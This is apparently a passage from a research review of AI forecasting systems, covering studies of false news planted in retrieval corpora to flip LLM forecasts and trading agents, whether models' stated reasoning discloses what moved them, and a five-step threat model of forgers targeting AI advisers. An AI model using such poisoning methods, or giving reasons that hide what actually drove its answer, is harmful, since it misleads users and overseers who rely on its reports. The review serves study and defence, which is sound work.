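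A forecaster can also search more selectively. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that first works out which quantities would determine the answer and then searches only for those. For the S&P 500 question, these might be the index's current level and how much it normally moves in two days. With GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events, the system averaged 12 searches and had a Brier score of 0.080. Searching first and building the model afterwards took 24 searches and scored 0.088. With only 37 events, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the score was no worse with half as many searches.

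## False reports planted to move a forecast

A search that finds genuine news can also find a false report that somebody published on purpose. Two studies from late 2026 measured how far such reports move forecasts. Lu and Zhang tested small open models in September, and *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested five commercial models in November. In both studies, a single false report often moved a forecast across 50%. The models were not clearly wrong to change their forecasts, because they could not check the report.

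### One report or several

Lu and Zhang used 500 settled ForecastBench questions and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. Their forecasters followed the general design of Halawi's system but ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers added false reports to the collection and compared the resulting forecasts with those made from the original collection.

One report per question, arguing for "yes", reversed 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% and raised probabilities by 0.13 on average. Three reports reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%.

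Some of these forecasts would have risen above 50% without the false report. The noise floor was about 12%, and five balanced articles moved 30% of the low forecasts above 50%. The researchers didn't test one balanced article on its own. If its effect would have been between those two figures, the content of one false report accounts for between 26 and 44 of the 56 percentage points.

Five false reports moved probabilities by 0.13 to 0.23 more than five balanced articles did, depending on the forecaster and the direction. The second to fifth false reports deserved almost no weight because all five had the same origin, but a forecaster could not easily have known this.

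Forecasts also rose with the number of articles when nobody had planted anything. They averaged 20% on questions where the system found no usable articles and 46% where it kept three to five. Part of that gap may be justified, because events that get more coverage may be more likely to happen. Comparing forecasts on the same 500 questions with and without retrieval avoids this problem. Retrieval raised the Qwen model's average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. A false report arguing for "yes" therefore pushes up forecasts that are already too high on average.

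One version of the Qwen forecaster had instructions to rely on base rates and be sceptical of single-source reports, and it kept only the articles it rated most relevant. It was more accurate than the plain version in normal use, but five false reports arguing for "yes" moved its forecasts further (0.22 beyond the placebo, against 0.18 for the plain version). A relevance filter offers little protection against false reports that address the exact question being forecast. The stricter filter removed more genuine articles than false ones, so false reports made up 3.7 of the 5 articles this version read, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the plain version.

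### Commercial models, and genuine news in the same place

*One Fabrication Is Enough* covers 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases, all from 2026. The researchers tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first test, they gave a model five news passages, including one from a false report, and compared its forecast with the one it made without the report. They calculated the reversal rate by taking the forecasts that opposed the report's direction when the model had not seen it, and finding the share that switched to that direction when it had.

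The reversal rate was 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the market questions. Without the false report, 17% of the opposed stock forecasts and 5% of the opposed market forecasts changed sides. On the stock questions, Grok 4.20 had the highest reversal rate, 97%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash shared the lowest, 75%. On the market questions, the four models tested all had rates between 73% and 77%.

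The stock figure makes the effect look larger than it was, because many of the original forecasts were close to zero and a small change could flip their sign. A change in forecast return from +0.2% to −0.8%, for example, counts as a reversal. The median change after a false report was one percentage point.

The share of opposed forecasts that false reports reversed also varied by subject, from 88% for politics and 83% for economic releases to only 51% for sports. Perhaps a team's record gives a model more evidence to weigh against one report. In a separate test on ForecastBench's own stock questions, the rate fell from 72% for forecasts seven days ahead to 54% for those 30 days ahead. This makes sense because one event usually explains less of a month's price movement than of a week's.

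The researchers put a genuine article in the same position to check whether any new article would have had the same effect. It changed 22% of decisions on stocks, compared with 64% for the false report, and 17% on the market questions, compared with 52%. The genuine article had about a third of the effect in both cases. On the market questions, however, 7% of decisions changed even when the false report never reached the model. Subtracting that 7% leaves about 45 points for the false reports and 10 for the genuine articles, so the genuine articles had closer to a quarter of the effect.

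This rules out the added text as the main cause, but it doesn't show that models find fiction more persuasive than fact. The genuine articles were recent news that the system hadn't already retrieved, and much of it probably had little bearing on the answer. The false reports described events that would matter a great deal if they had happened. Forecasts should move as far in response to a true report of an equally important event, and they probably would.

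### When the system does its own searching

A false report can harm a forecast only if the forecaster finds it, so in a second test the researchers added the report to an archive and let each system search as it normally would. One system searched once and made one forecast. The other two were versions of the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system that the researchers built from published descriptions. The AIA version has ten agents that search separately, and the Grok version averages eight independent forecasts.

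The table shows how often each system found the report and how often its opposed forecasts changed sides. The second figure includes cases where the system did not find the report.

| Questions | Single search: found (%) | Reversed (%) | AIA: found (%) | Reversed (%) | Grok: found (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17 | 33 | 88 | 33 | 90 | 41 |
| Sports | 23 | 16 | 88 | 22 | 85 | 26 |
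| Politics | 33 | 31 | 98 | 63 | 97 | 74 |
| Economic releases | 28 | 30 | 89 | 46 | 83 | 57 |

The wide searches that help these systems find useful news also found the false report about nine times in ten. The single search and the AIA system reversed equally often on stocks, but probably for different reasons. When the single search missed the report, about 20% of the opposed stock forecasts still reversed, so most of its 33% reversal rate is noise. The AIA system nearly always found the report, which probably caused most of its reversals.

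Reading more passages did reduce the false report's influence once a system had found it. An AIA agent read about 22 passages rather than five. When the researchers ensured that every system saw the report, the AIA version reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that the report opposed, compared with 80% for the single search using the same three models. When the larger systems used Grok 4.20, this advantage disappeared, and both reversed more than 90%.

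The 90% figure may be too high for the real systems. The researchers' archives held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and a false report would compete with far more text on the open web. Even in these archives, the single search found the false report for only 5% of the questions about whether a price would pass some level, because so many genuine price reports ranked higher.

### Trading systems

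Trading agents, which turn news into orders to buy or sell, react similarly. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 15 American stocks. False reports changed 62% of its decisions on average, while its decisions never changed in 150 repeat runs without them. When the researchers mixed false reports into a real news feed, four inexpensive models changed between 46% and 72% of their decisions. This test used the 12 reports that had worked best on the first agent, so the average false report would probably change fewer decisions. In a similar test of five strong reports, GPT-5 changed 45% of its decisions, about the same as the older GPT-4o.

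Other results vary widely. In *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), false items made up 69% of what a Bitcoin trading agent retrieved but changed only 27% of its decisions. In *TradeTrap* (2025), false news cut one agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 4.34 to 3.20. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, was affected less. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation, which reduced annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, but the average loss was about 3.5% of cumulative returns.

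### Why average accuracy hides the harm

On the stock questions in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the forecasts didn't get worse under attack, so an operator watching for a drop in accuracy would not have noticed. The table shows how often the forecasts got the direction of the price right.

| Stock questions | Without the false report (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Report's direction turned out wrong (87 questions) | 50 | 15 |
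| Report's direction turned out right (96 questions) | 46 | 86 |
| All | 48 | 52 |

The models predicted short-term share prices hardly better than chance. The false reports described invented events, so the directions they argued for were no more reliable. Following the reports therefore left the models' average accuracy about the same, but it let whoever wrote them decide which way the forecasts pointed, and anyone trading on those forecasts would in effect be making the trades the attacker chose.

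The harm stays hidden only if the reports are right about as often as the forecaster would have been. Most of the events in Lu and Zhang's questions didn't happen, so the effect on accuracy depended heavily on which answer the reports supported. Five reports arguing for "yes" worsened the more careful Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.432, while five arguing for "no" improved it slightly, to 0.177. An operator who watched only the score would have noticed the first attack but might have mistaken the second for an improvement in the forecaster. On the prediction-market questions in the November study, the false reports mostly argued against the side the market favoured, so following them should usually have made the forecasts less accurate.

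Profits can hide an attack in the same way. In a two-month simulation by Wang and Saxena, a campaign of false good news left $10,000 trading accounts $1,309 better off on average, because the stocks it made the agent buy generally rose. The accounts also became riskier, and their largest falls from a peak grew by 7.9 percentage points on average. The system that Rizvani and colleagues attacked still made a profit, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

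### Two false reports that disagree

Someone may want to make a forecast useless rather than push it in a particular direction. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested this by giving the models two false reports that pointed in opposite directions on 41 stock questions. The expected result was cautious forecasts close to zero.

When the models were given one false report, 86% of their forecasts pointed in its direction. Adding an opposing false report reduced this to 44% but didn't make the forecasts cautious. The share of forecasts too small to act on was 68% with no false report, 30% with one and 31% with both. The median forecast was 1.9 times as large with both reports as with neither.

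A large forecast isn't necessarily a mistake here. In the example the researchers printed, the two reports describe separate events that could both have been true. If good news justifies a return of +5% and bad news a return of −3%, the best single forecast is +2%, not zero. The models also had to answer with one number, which can't show that the range of possible outcomes had widened. Asking for a probability would have tested caution better.

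The effect of order is harder to defend. When the first report moved to second place, the share of forecasts that followed it fell from 44% to 35%. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash forecast a five-day return on Texas Instruments shares of +0.6% with neither report, +4.0% with the favourable report first and −6.5% with the unfavourable one first. According to the instructions, the passages were in order of relevance, but that can hardly justify a difference of 10.5 percentage points.

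The AIA system was steadier. Its agents disagreed and their forecasts partly cancelled out, so the opposing report cut the share of forecasts that followed the first report from 79% to 53%. Even so, more of its forecasts were large enough to act on than when it had read no false reports.

### The publisher's name

Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where a report comes from. They put different publishers' names on the same false reports. Five reports raised forecasts by 0.215 under the names of major news agencies, 0.212 under obscure names and 0.214 under the names that appeared most often in the collection.

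However, the models may never have seen the publishers' names. The prompts printed in the paper have no field for the publisher, and the system reduces each article to a list of points before the forecasting model reads it. So although a publisher's name made no difference to this system, the result doesn't show that the model would have ignored a name included in its prompt.

Other models do respond to sources they can see. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured government agencies over social media users. They generally ranked newspapers between the two and preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. But a source's track record had little influence on some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

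The models in the November study saw a source's name and a date beside each passage, and were warned that the evidence might be unreliable. They still followed the false reports. The researchers didn't test whether changing the source's name had an effect.

What a report says about its own sources can greatly affect a model's decisions. Wang and Saxena found that one false report changed every decision when it included wording that made it sound credible, but changed none when they removed that wording and kept the claim the same. Anyone can write such wording, so it is a poor guide to whether a report is true. A publisher's name has the same weakness unless the system can confirm that the article came from that publisher.

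### Asking the model whether a report is false

One explanation for these results is that the models can't tell a false report from a true one. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested this by showing four models 975 passages, one at a time, and asking whether each was fabricated. The first two columns of figures give the percentage that each model called fabricated. The last two are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

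| Model | False passages flagged (%) | Genuine passages flagged (%) | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged passage is false, if 1 in 100 is (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92 | 20 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100 | 42 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 53 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 68 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All four | 98 | 46 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Catching 98% of the fabrications does not by itself show that a model can tell them from genuine reports, because a model that called everything fabricated would catch them all. If false reports are rare, nearly every flagged passage is genuine, and a forecaster that discarded every flagged passage would lose almost half its news. The absence of a flag is more informative, because a genuine passage is about 26 times as likely as a false one to go unflagged.

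The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, picking the right one 94% of the time, against 20% by chance. They can apparently rank passages by how suspicious they look but set a poor threshold for calling one fabricated. The false report was the first of the five in the forecasting test. If the researchers kept that order here, a habit of choosing the first passage may have raised the score.

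The models may also be recognising a style of writing rather than a false claim. A model can't look up an event from after its training, so a surprising true story and an invented one may look equally doubtful. Wang and Saxena make a similar argument about breaking news, concluding that a system can't tell a false report from a genuine one of the same kind by the text alone, and needs either the report's source or other evidence to compare it with.

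### Error or reasonable default

If a forecaster can't verify a report, how far should it move? The answer depends on how often people plant such reports. Let a be the share of cases in which a genuine report appears before the event happens, b the share in which one appears although the event never happens, and c the share of both kinds of case in which somebody plants a false one. The likelihood ratio is then

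(a + c) / (b + c)

Suppose the forecaster of the dock dispute finds a report that the union has set a strike date. Genuine reports like this appear in 40% of the disputes that end in a strike and in 0.5% of the others, where the union calls the strike off. This likelihood ratio of 80 raises the forecast from 20% to 95%.

If forgers plant the same report in a further 1% of both kinds of dispute, the ratio drops to 41/1.5, or about 27, and the right forecast is 87%. If they plant it in a further 10%, the ratio is 50/10.5, or about 4.8, and the right forecast is 54%. More than half of all such reports are then false, but a forecaster that starts at 20% should still go above 50% when it reads one, so a reversal is not proof of bad judgment. Every test report in the experiments was false, but the forecasters had no reason to expect that.

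People also act on news before they can check it. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. A trader who always waited for confirmation would avoid such losses but would react late to all genuine news.

The first reason to fault the models is the missing coverage, since a strike date at a major port would interest many newspapers. Suppose that by the time the forecaster searches, other outlets have confirmed 90% of the genuine reports but repeated only 5% of the planted ones. The table shows the right forecast for the strike with and without this information.

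| Disputes with a planted report | Forecaster sees only the report (%) | Forecaster also knows that no other outlet has the story (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| 1% | 87 | 55 |
| 10% | 54 | 26 |

If no other outlet confirms a report, it loses much of its value as evidence, even when forgery is fairly rare. A system that runs dozens of searches can often find out whether other outlets have the story, but a model that reads only five passages can't.

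A forger also chooses what to be wrong about. Kawada and Kellis give a formula for how far a source's claim should move a reader:

change in log-odds = ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln ν

Here r is how often the source is right, and ν is the probability that it makes this particular claim when it is wrong. Suppose that any of 18 companies is equally likely to have bought the port, and that a source which is right 90% of the time names one of them. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly across the 17 companies that didn't buy the port, ν is 1/17 and the probability for the named company rises from 6% to 90%. If forgers cause all the mistakes and always name the company they have bet on, ν is 1 and the probability rises only to 35%. A reader who knows that news is usually right, but forgets that forgers choose which company to name, will raise the probability much too far. Forgeries are also likely to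 be more common on the questions that are most valuable to manipulate than in news overall.

There is also evidence that some models would follow a claim even if the prompt showed that it was worthless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. Hints from "my dog" and "my friend" had almost the same effect, and hints from a professor had more. In another test, the hint came from a predictor whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint is an irrelevant cue. A hint from a predictor that is never right should make the suggested answer less likely. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B moved substantially towards the hint in both cases. They did move away from an option when the hint said that it was not the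 answer, so they could use negative information when it was explicit.

Those models are tiny, and larger ones may handle stated accuracy better. But Kawada and Kellis found a related failure in logic puzzles, where models could check a proposed answer themselves. Models that correctly rejected an invalid answer when asked about it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the puzzle, which is not a sensible response to uncertainty.

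Following a report is usually a reasonable default for a forecaster that reads a few passages once, as long as false reports are rare. It is less reasonable for systems that search widely, because they could notice that no other source has the story. The rebuilt AIA and Grok systems still reversed 63% and 74%, respectively, of their politics forecasts that a false report contradicted. Some of these reversals are excusable because the systems had small archives, where a real event might also have appeared only once.

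## Whether the stated reasons show what moved the forecast

A user who can see that a forecast depends on one unconfirmed report can check the report or discount the forecast. This works only if the reasons a forecaster gives are the ones that moved the forecast. The reasons people give are often not the real ones, especially when the real cause looks trivial. In the main study of language model forecasters, the written reasoning nearly always mentioned a false article that had changed the forecast, but was less reliable about genuine articles.

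### Reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, virtually all of the shoppers said it had not.

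In an anchoring experiment, students learned how one person had behaved and then estimated the average behaviour of a group. That person's behaviour strongly influenced some of their estimates and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. In another study, a power saw ran outside a film showing, and 55% of the audience reported that the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although their ratings were no lower than other viewers'.

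Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused it. To test this, the researchers varied five details in a job applicant's file, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women read the file and reported how each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have.

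For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For judgments of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did no better. So even a correct reason is weak evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider could have guessed it.

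### Stated weights and fitted weights

Policy-capturing studies make the same comparison with numbers. They fit a regression to a judge's decisions, as in the lens model, and compare the fitted cue weights with the ones the judge reports.

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies using 11 cues, such as dividend yield and recent earnings, and then divide 100 points among the cues by importance. The first broker had picked the 11 cues himself as the fewest he could comfortably use, yet only six had a significant effect of their own on his ratings. His points still matched one measure of the weights fitted to his ratings very closely, while the second broker's points matched less well.

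On another measure, both brokers seemed to have poor insight. The first measure weights each cue by the size of its effect, and the second by the square of that size. If one cue moves ratings twice as far as another, the two cues get 67% and 33% of the weight on the first measure, but 80% and 20% on the second. The same judge can therefore seem to have good or poor insight depending on the measure.

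In a 1971 review of such studies, Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies between reported and fitted weights wherever they could compare the two. Nisbett and Wilson point out that nearly all of those studies also found some agreement, but suggest that the stockbrokers and clinical psychologists who took part may simply have remembered the rules they had learned in training.

More recent evidence suggests that people have better insight into their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes. The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute,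 which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated people's insight into their own judgments by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, when only 40% of their participants did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that stated weights can also match inferred weights poorly, even when people have insight, because their judgments are inconsistent or the cues don't correspond to the qualities they had in mind.

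The older and newer results may also differ because the studies used different kinds of cues. People consider a home's size a reason to choose it, but they don't think of a stocking's position on a table that way. If so, a human forecaster would probably report the influence of a newspaper story fairly well but miss the influence of an anchor or the order of the articles.

### Asking a model about its weights

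Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, a policy-capturing study of GPT-4o, gave each of 100 characters random weights on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, might prefer apartments with low ceilings. They trained the model on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights, then asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for that character.

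The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights fitted to its choices. For the same model without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. Training the model on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that continued training on the choices alone can produce accurate reports. The internal components behind the choice and the report overlapped more in models that reported accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) presents a more sceptical view. In its tests of self-report, a simple classifier using the input text did as well as the model, much like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders.

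These experiments concern a model's general preferences. A user of forecasts needs to know what influenced a particular answer, and models seem less reliable at reporting this. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned hints that had demonstrably influenced their answers only 25–39% of the time.

### Removing a genuine article

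Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on forecasts in July. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by further training the small open model Qwen3-8B to forecast. Most questions came with five news articles. One question, for example, was where a court would hold a hearing. The model had to write out its reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

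In the first test, the researchers removed one article at a time and averaged the stated probability over three attempts. They measured how much the reasoning changed by comparing the words and character sequences in the texts, then subtracted the change expected between attempts with the same articles. In the second test, they added a false article written by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet also judged whether the reasoning cited it.

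| | Genuine article removed | False article inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,303 removals on 354 questions | 489 questions |
| How the researchers assessed the reasoning | Text similarity | A language model as judge |
| Cases where the article influenced the forecast | 460 | 409 |
| Influence not visible in the reasoning | 107 (23%) | 12 (2.9%) |

In the removal test, an article counted as influential if removing it moved the forecast probability by more than 0.05. Across all removals, changes in the forecast were only weakly correlated with changes in the reasoning (0.22).

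The 23% is a rough figure, because some of the 107 cases may have been random movements that the reasoning could not be expected to reflect. Sarfati and colleagues counted 35% of removals as influential. If the stated probability varied between attempts with a standard deviation of just under 7 percentage points, two averages of three attempts each would differ by more than 5 points that often by chance alone. Variation of this size is plausible, since the small forecaster that Lu and Zhang tested moved by 6 points on average between identical runs, even though each of its forecasts was the median of five.

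The figure could also be too low, because the researchers counted reasoning as changed if it differed even slightly more than expected, which would happen about half the time with unaffected reasoning. The test also missed some influential articles. If removing an article switched the model's forecast from one courthouse to another with the same confidence, the stated probability would not have changed.

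Repeated news may also shift a forecast without the stated reasons showing it. If two articles report that talks have broken down, the model may write "talks have broken down" whether it reads one or both, but be more confident after reading both. Its stated reasons would then include the right event but not show that the model had counted it twice.

### Inserting a false one

The model followed the false article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. It mentioned the article but did not follow it on 14.7%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. That last group makes up 2.9% of the questions on which the model followed the article, which is the figure in the table.

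This test was lenient because it counted a question as disclosed if any of the three attempts cited the article. Counting each attempt separately raises the undisclosed share to only 3.8%. A judge from the same family as the article's writer might make systematic mistakes, but checking whether a text cites a known article is fairly easy. Judging whether the model accepted the article or merely considered it is harder.

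Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing the 2.9% directly with the 23% because the denominators differ. The tests also measured the reasoning differently. When an article was removed, the text could stay the same whether or not it had mentioned that article, whereas the judge in the insertion test looked for a citation.

Models admitted using the hints far less often than they admitted using news articles. A forecaster is supposed to use news, so an article is an acceptable reason to give, while a hint about the answer usually isn't. If models tend to cite reasons that seem plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did, their reasoning will be most informative about cues that look like evidence and least informative about anchors, text order and irrelevant passages. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks.

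### What a probe can detect

Like Laubrock's probes, the ones in this study are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, which consist of a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. They first condense the activations from many tokens into one summary and then calculate

score = W · φ(X) + b

where X is the set of activations, φ is the method of condensing them, and W and b are values learned from forecasts with known outcomes. The score gives an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct.

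The probe's estimates were better calibrated than the probabilities the model stated. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. But both separated correct forecasts from wrong ones equally well, so the probe's advantage was only in how its probabilities were scaled. Rescaling the stated probabilities might achieve much of the same improvement. On maths problems, rescaling worked slightly better than a probe for one of the two models tested.

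Sarfati and colleagues then compared the probe's estimates before and after each removal or insertion. Over all 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.57 with the size of the change in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. That figure was 79% in the 107 cases with unchanged reasoning.

The probe detects a change in the model's confidence, so "lie detector", the researchers' term for it, is too strong. A user with both forecasts can already see that change in the stated probabilities, and the probe doesn't identify the article responsible. A model can also omit something from its reasons without lying, just as the shoppers weren't lying about the stockings. The correlation of 0.57 includes the false articles, whereas the 0.22 for the written reasoning comes only from the removals, so the gap between them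 may partly reflect the different cases.

### Forecasts fixed before the reasoning

In another test, the researchers made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately by supplying an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the main test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. The figures for two other question sets were 64% and 56%. Its confidence with and without reasoning was also strongly correlated, at 0.90 on the main set.

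A match of 67% may still be consistent with a forecast that is already fixed, because even with full reasoning, the 8B model's repeated answers agreed with its most common one at most 66% of the time. An answer given without reasoning may therefore differ from a reasoned answer little more than two reasoned answers differ from each other.

Reasoning raised the 32B model's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and made the model settle more firmly on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Often the articles didn't contain the right answer. The 8B model was right on 86–94% of questions when an article mentioned the answer and on 26–33% when none did. Someone could easily mislead a model that relies so heavily on the articles by planting a false answer in one.

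The forecast is fixed after the model reads the articles but before it writes its reasoning. A false report may therefore have had most of its effect before the reasoning begins, and the reasoning may mainly justify the forecast. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer fixed this way a pre-committed answer.

This may be less true of harder problems and larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy recall questions, they could decode the final answer from the models' activations long before it was apparent in the text. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work the answer out as they wrote. The models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change of belief. In earlier experiments, reasoning also reduced the effects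 of nonsense text and article position, so it can do more than justify a first impression.

### A reason can be disclosed and still be false

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a dock strike at 95% and cites the report of a strike date as its reason. The explanation correctly identifies what moved the forecast, but the right probability could be as low as 26%, as it was when forgeries were common and no other outlet had the story. To correct the forecast, a reader would need to know where the report came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. A specific, sensible reason may even make the reader more confident in the forecast.

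In the insertion test, the model usually mentioned the false article without doubting it. It both mentioned and resisted the article on only about one question in seven. A warning in the explanation wouldn't be enough if the model then ignored it, just as some models correctly named the source with the better track record and then ignored that information. Larger models may doubt false articles more often or mention them less often, but these tests didn't examine either possibility.

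A system could report what the forecast would have been without each article, instead of relying on the model's explanation. If single attempts vary by just under 7 points, distinguishing a shift of 5 points from noise would take about 14 attempts with all the articles and another 14 with each article removed, or 84 for a question with five articles. Immediate answers might make this affordable, because Sarfati and colleagues found them 50 to 70 times cheaper than reasoned ones. The system should also remove all copies of a story together, since a forecast that depends entirely on the story may not change when only one copy is removed.

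## The risk to people who rely on AI advisers

A forecast that depends on one false story does no harm until somebody acts on it. The case that AI advisers put their users at risk therefore has to run from the forger's motive to the user's decision. It has five premises:

1. Somebody gains by moving an adviser's forecast.
2. That person can get text into what the adviser reads.
3. The adviser gives the text weight.
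4. The user acts on the advice.
5. Nothing corrects the error in time.

All five premises have to hold in the same case. If they were independent and each held 80% of the time, they would all hold only 33% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the forger chooses the target and will prefer a question on which the other premises are likely to hold too.

The third premise has the most direct evidence. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the commercial models reversed about three quarters or more of the forecasts that a false report contradicted, although following a report can be reasonable when forgeries are rare. The other four premises depend on markets, publishers and users as well as models.

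### What a forger stands to gain

Suppose a prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if the dockworkers strike, and a trader buys 10,000 of them at 20 cents each. The trader then plants the story that talks have failed. If people who follow AI advice push the price to 43 cents, the trader can sell the contracts for $4,300 and make $2,300 whether or not there is a strike. The real profit would be smaller, because selling that many contracts pushes the price back down.

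A stock market case shows how this works and how little it can pay. In May 2015, a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared in EDGAR, the official database of American company filings, and Avon's shares rose 20%. The SEC (2015), the regulator that runs the database, alleged that a Bulgarian trader sold almost half of a losing position during the rise and made about $5,000 more than he otherwise would have. It also charged the defendants over a false 2014 press release, from which two accounts allegedly made more than $20,000.

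In *Here's how much the Avon stock fraudster who infiltrated the SEC made*, Gandel (2015) reports that the trader still lost about $85,000 overall on his Avon position. The company disowned the offer almost immediately, and most people soon recognised the hoax. Gandel doubted that such small sums would attract imitators.

However, the Avon case is weak evidence that forgery is unprofitable. Regulators can only publish the cases they detect, so those cases would not include a forger who made a lot of money without being caught. The same 20% rise would also have earned far more for a forger with a larger position.

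*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) examines fraudulent articles exposed by an undercover SEC investigation. The articles increased trading by private investors and raised share prices. In a separate study summarised by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), writers of fake financial news favoured companies whose accounts were hard to understand, and published more in the days before quarterly results. Both choices make sense if forgers look for readers who are paying attention but can't easily check the claims.

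All this evidence concerns people and conventional trading programs. Searches found no documented case of anyone making money by misleading an AI forecaster. The motive clearly exists, but nobody has shown how often people act on it by targeting AI advisers.

### Getting a story in front of an adviser

The Avon offer appeared in an official database, which many systems would treat as one of their best sources. Commercial press-release services have carried false news too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* cites a false 2021 release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

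A more recent incident involved the Institute for the Study of War, the think tank that the models in Khandoga and colleagues' Ukraine study cited most. In November 2025, shortly before Polymarket settled bets on the town of Myrnohrad, somebody altered the institute's public map to show a Russian advance there. The institute removed the edit and said it was unauthorised. The news site 404 Media reported the connection with the betting, but the timing doesn't prove that the editor had a financial motive. Traders were using the map to settle the bet as well as to forecast the result, so the edit threatened the market differently from a planted report.

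Propaganda can reach chatbots as well. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in about a third of its tests. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They concluded that the chatbots mostly cited these sites on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was known to promote, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

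An experiment by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain in February 2026 fits that explanation. He published a made-up article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the claim. Nobody else had written about the subject.

A false story about a major election would have to compete with thousands of genuine reports. One about the dock dispute would have less competition, since a strike at a small port might receive only a few local articles. The two reconstructed forecasting systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough* found the false report about nine times in ten, but they searched small archives. The researchers chose not to repeat the test on the live web because they would have had to publish false financial news, so the rate there is unknown.

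### How far people follow a forecast

People usually move about halfway towards advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. They gave the recommendation an estimated weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI and 0.55 when it came from either a personal AI or a human expert. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the three weights may not differ. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than initial ones, so following the advice was generally sensible.

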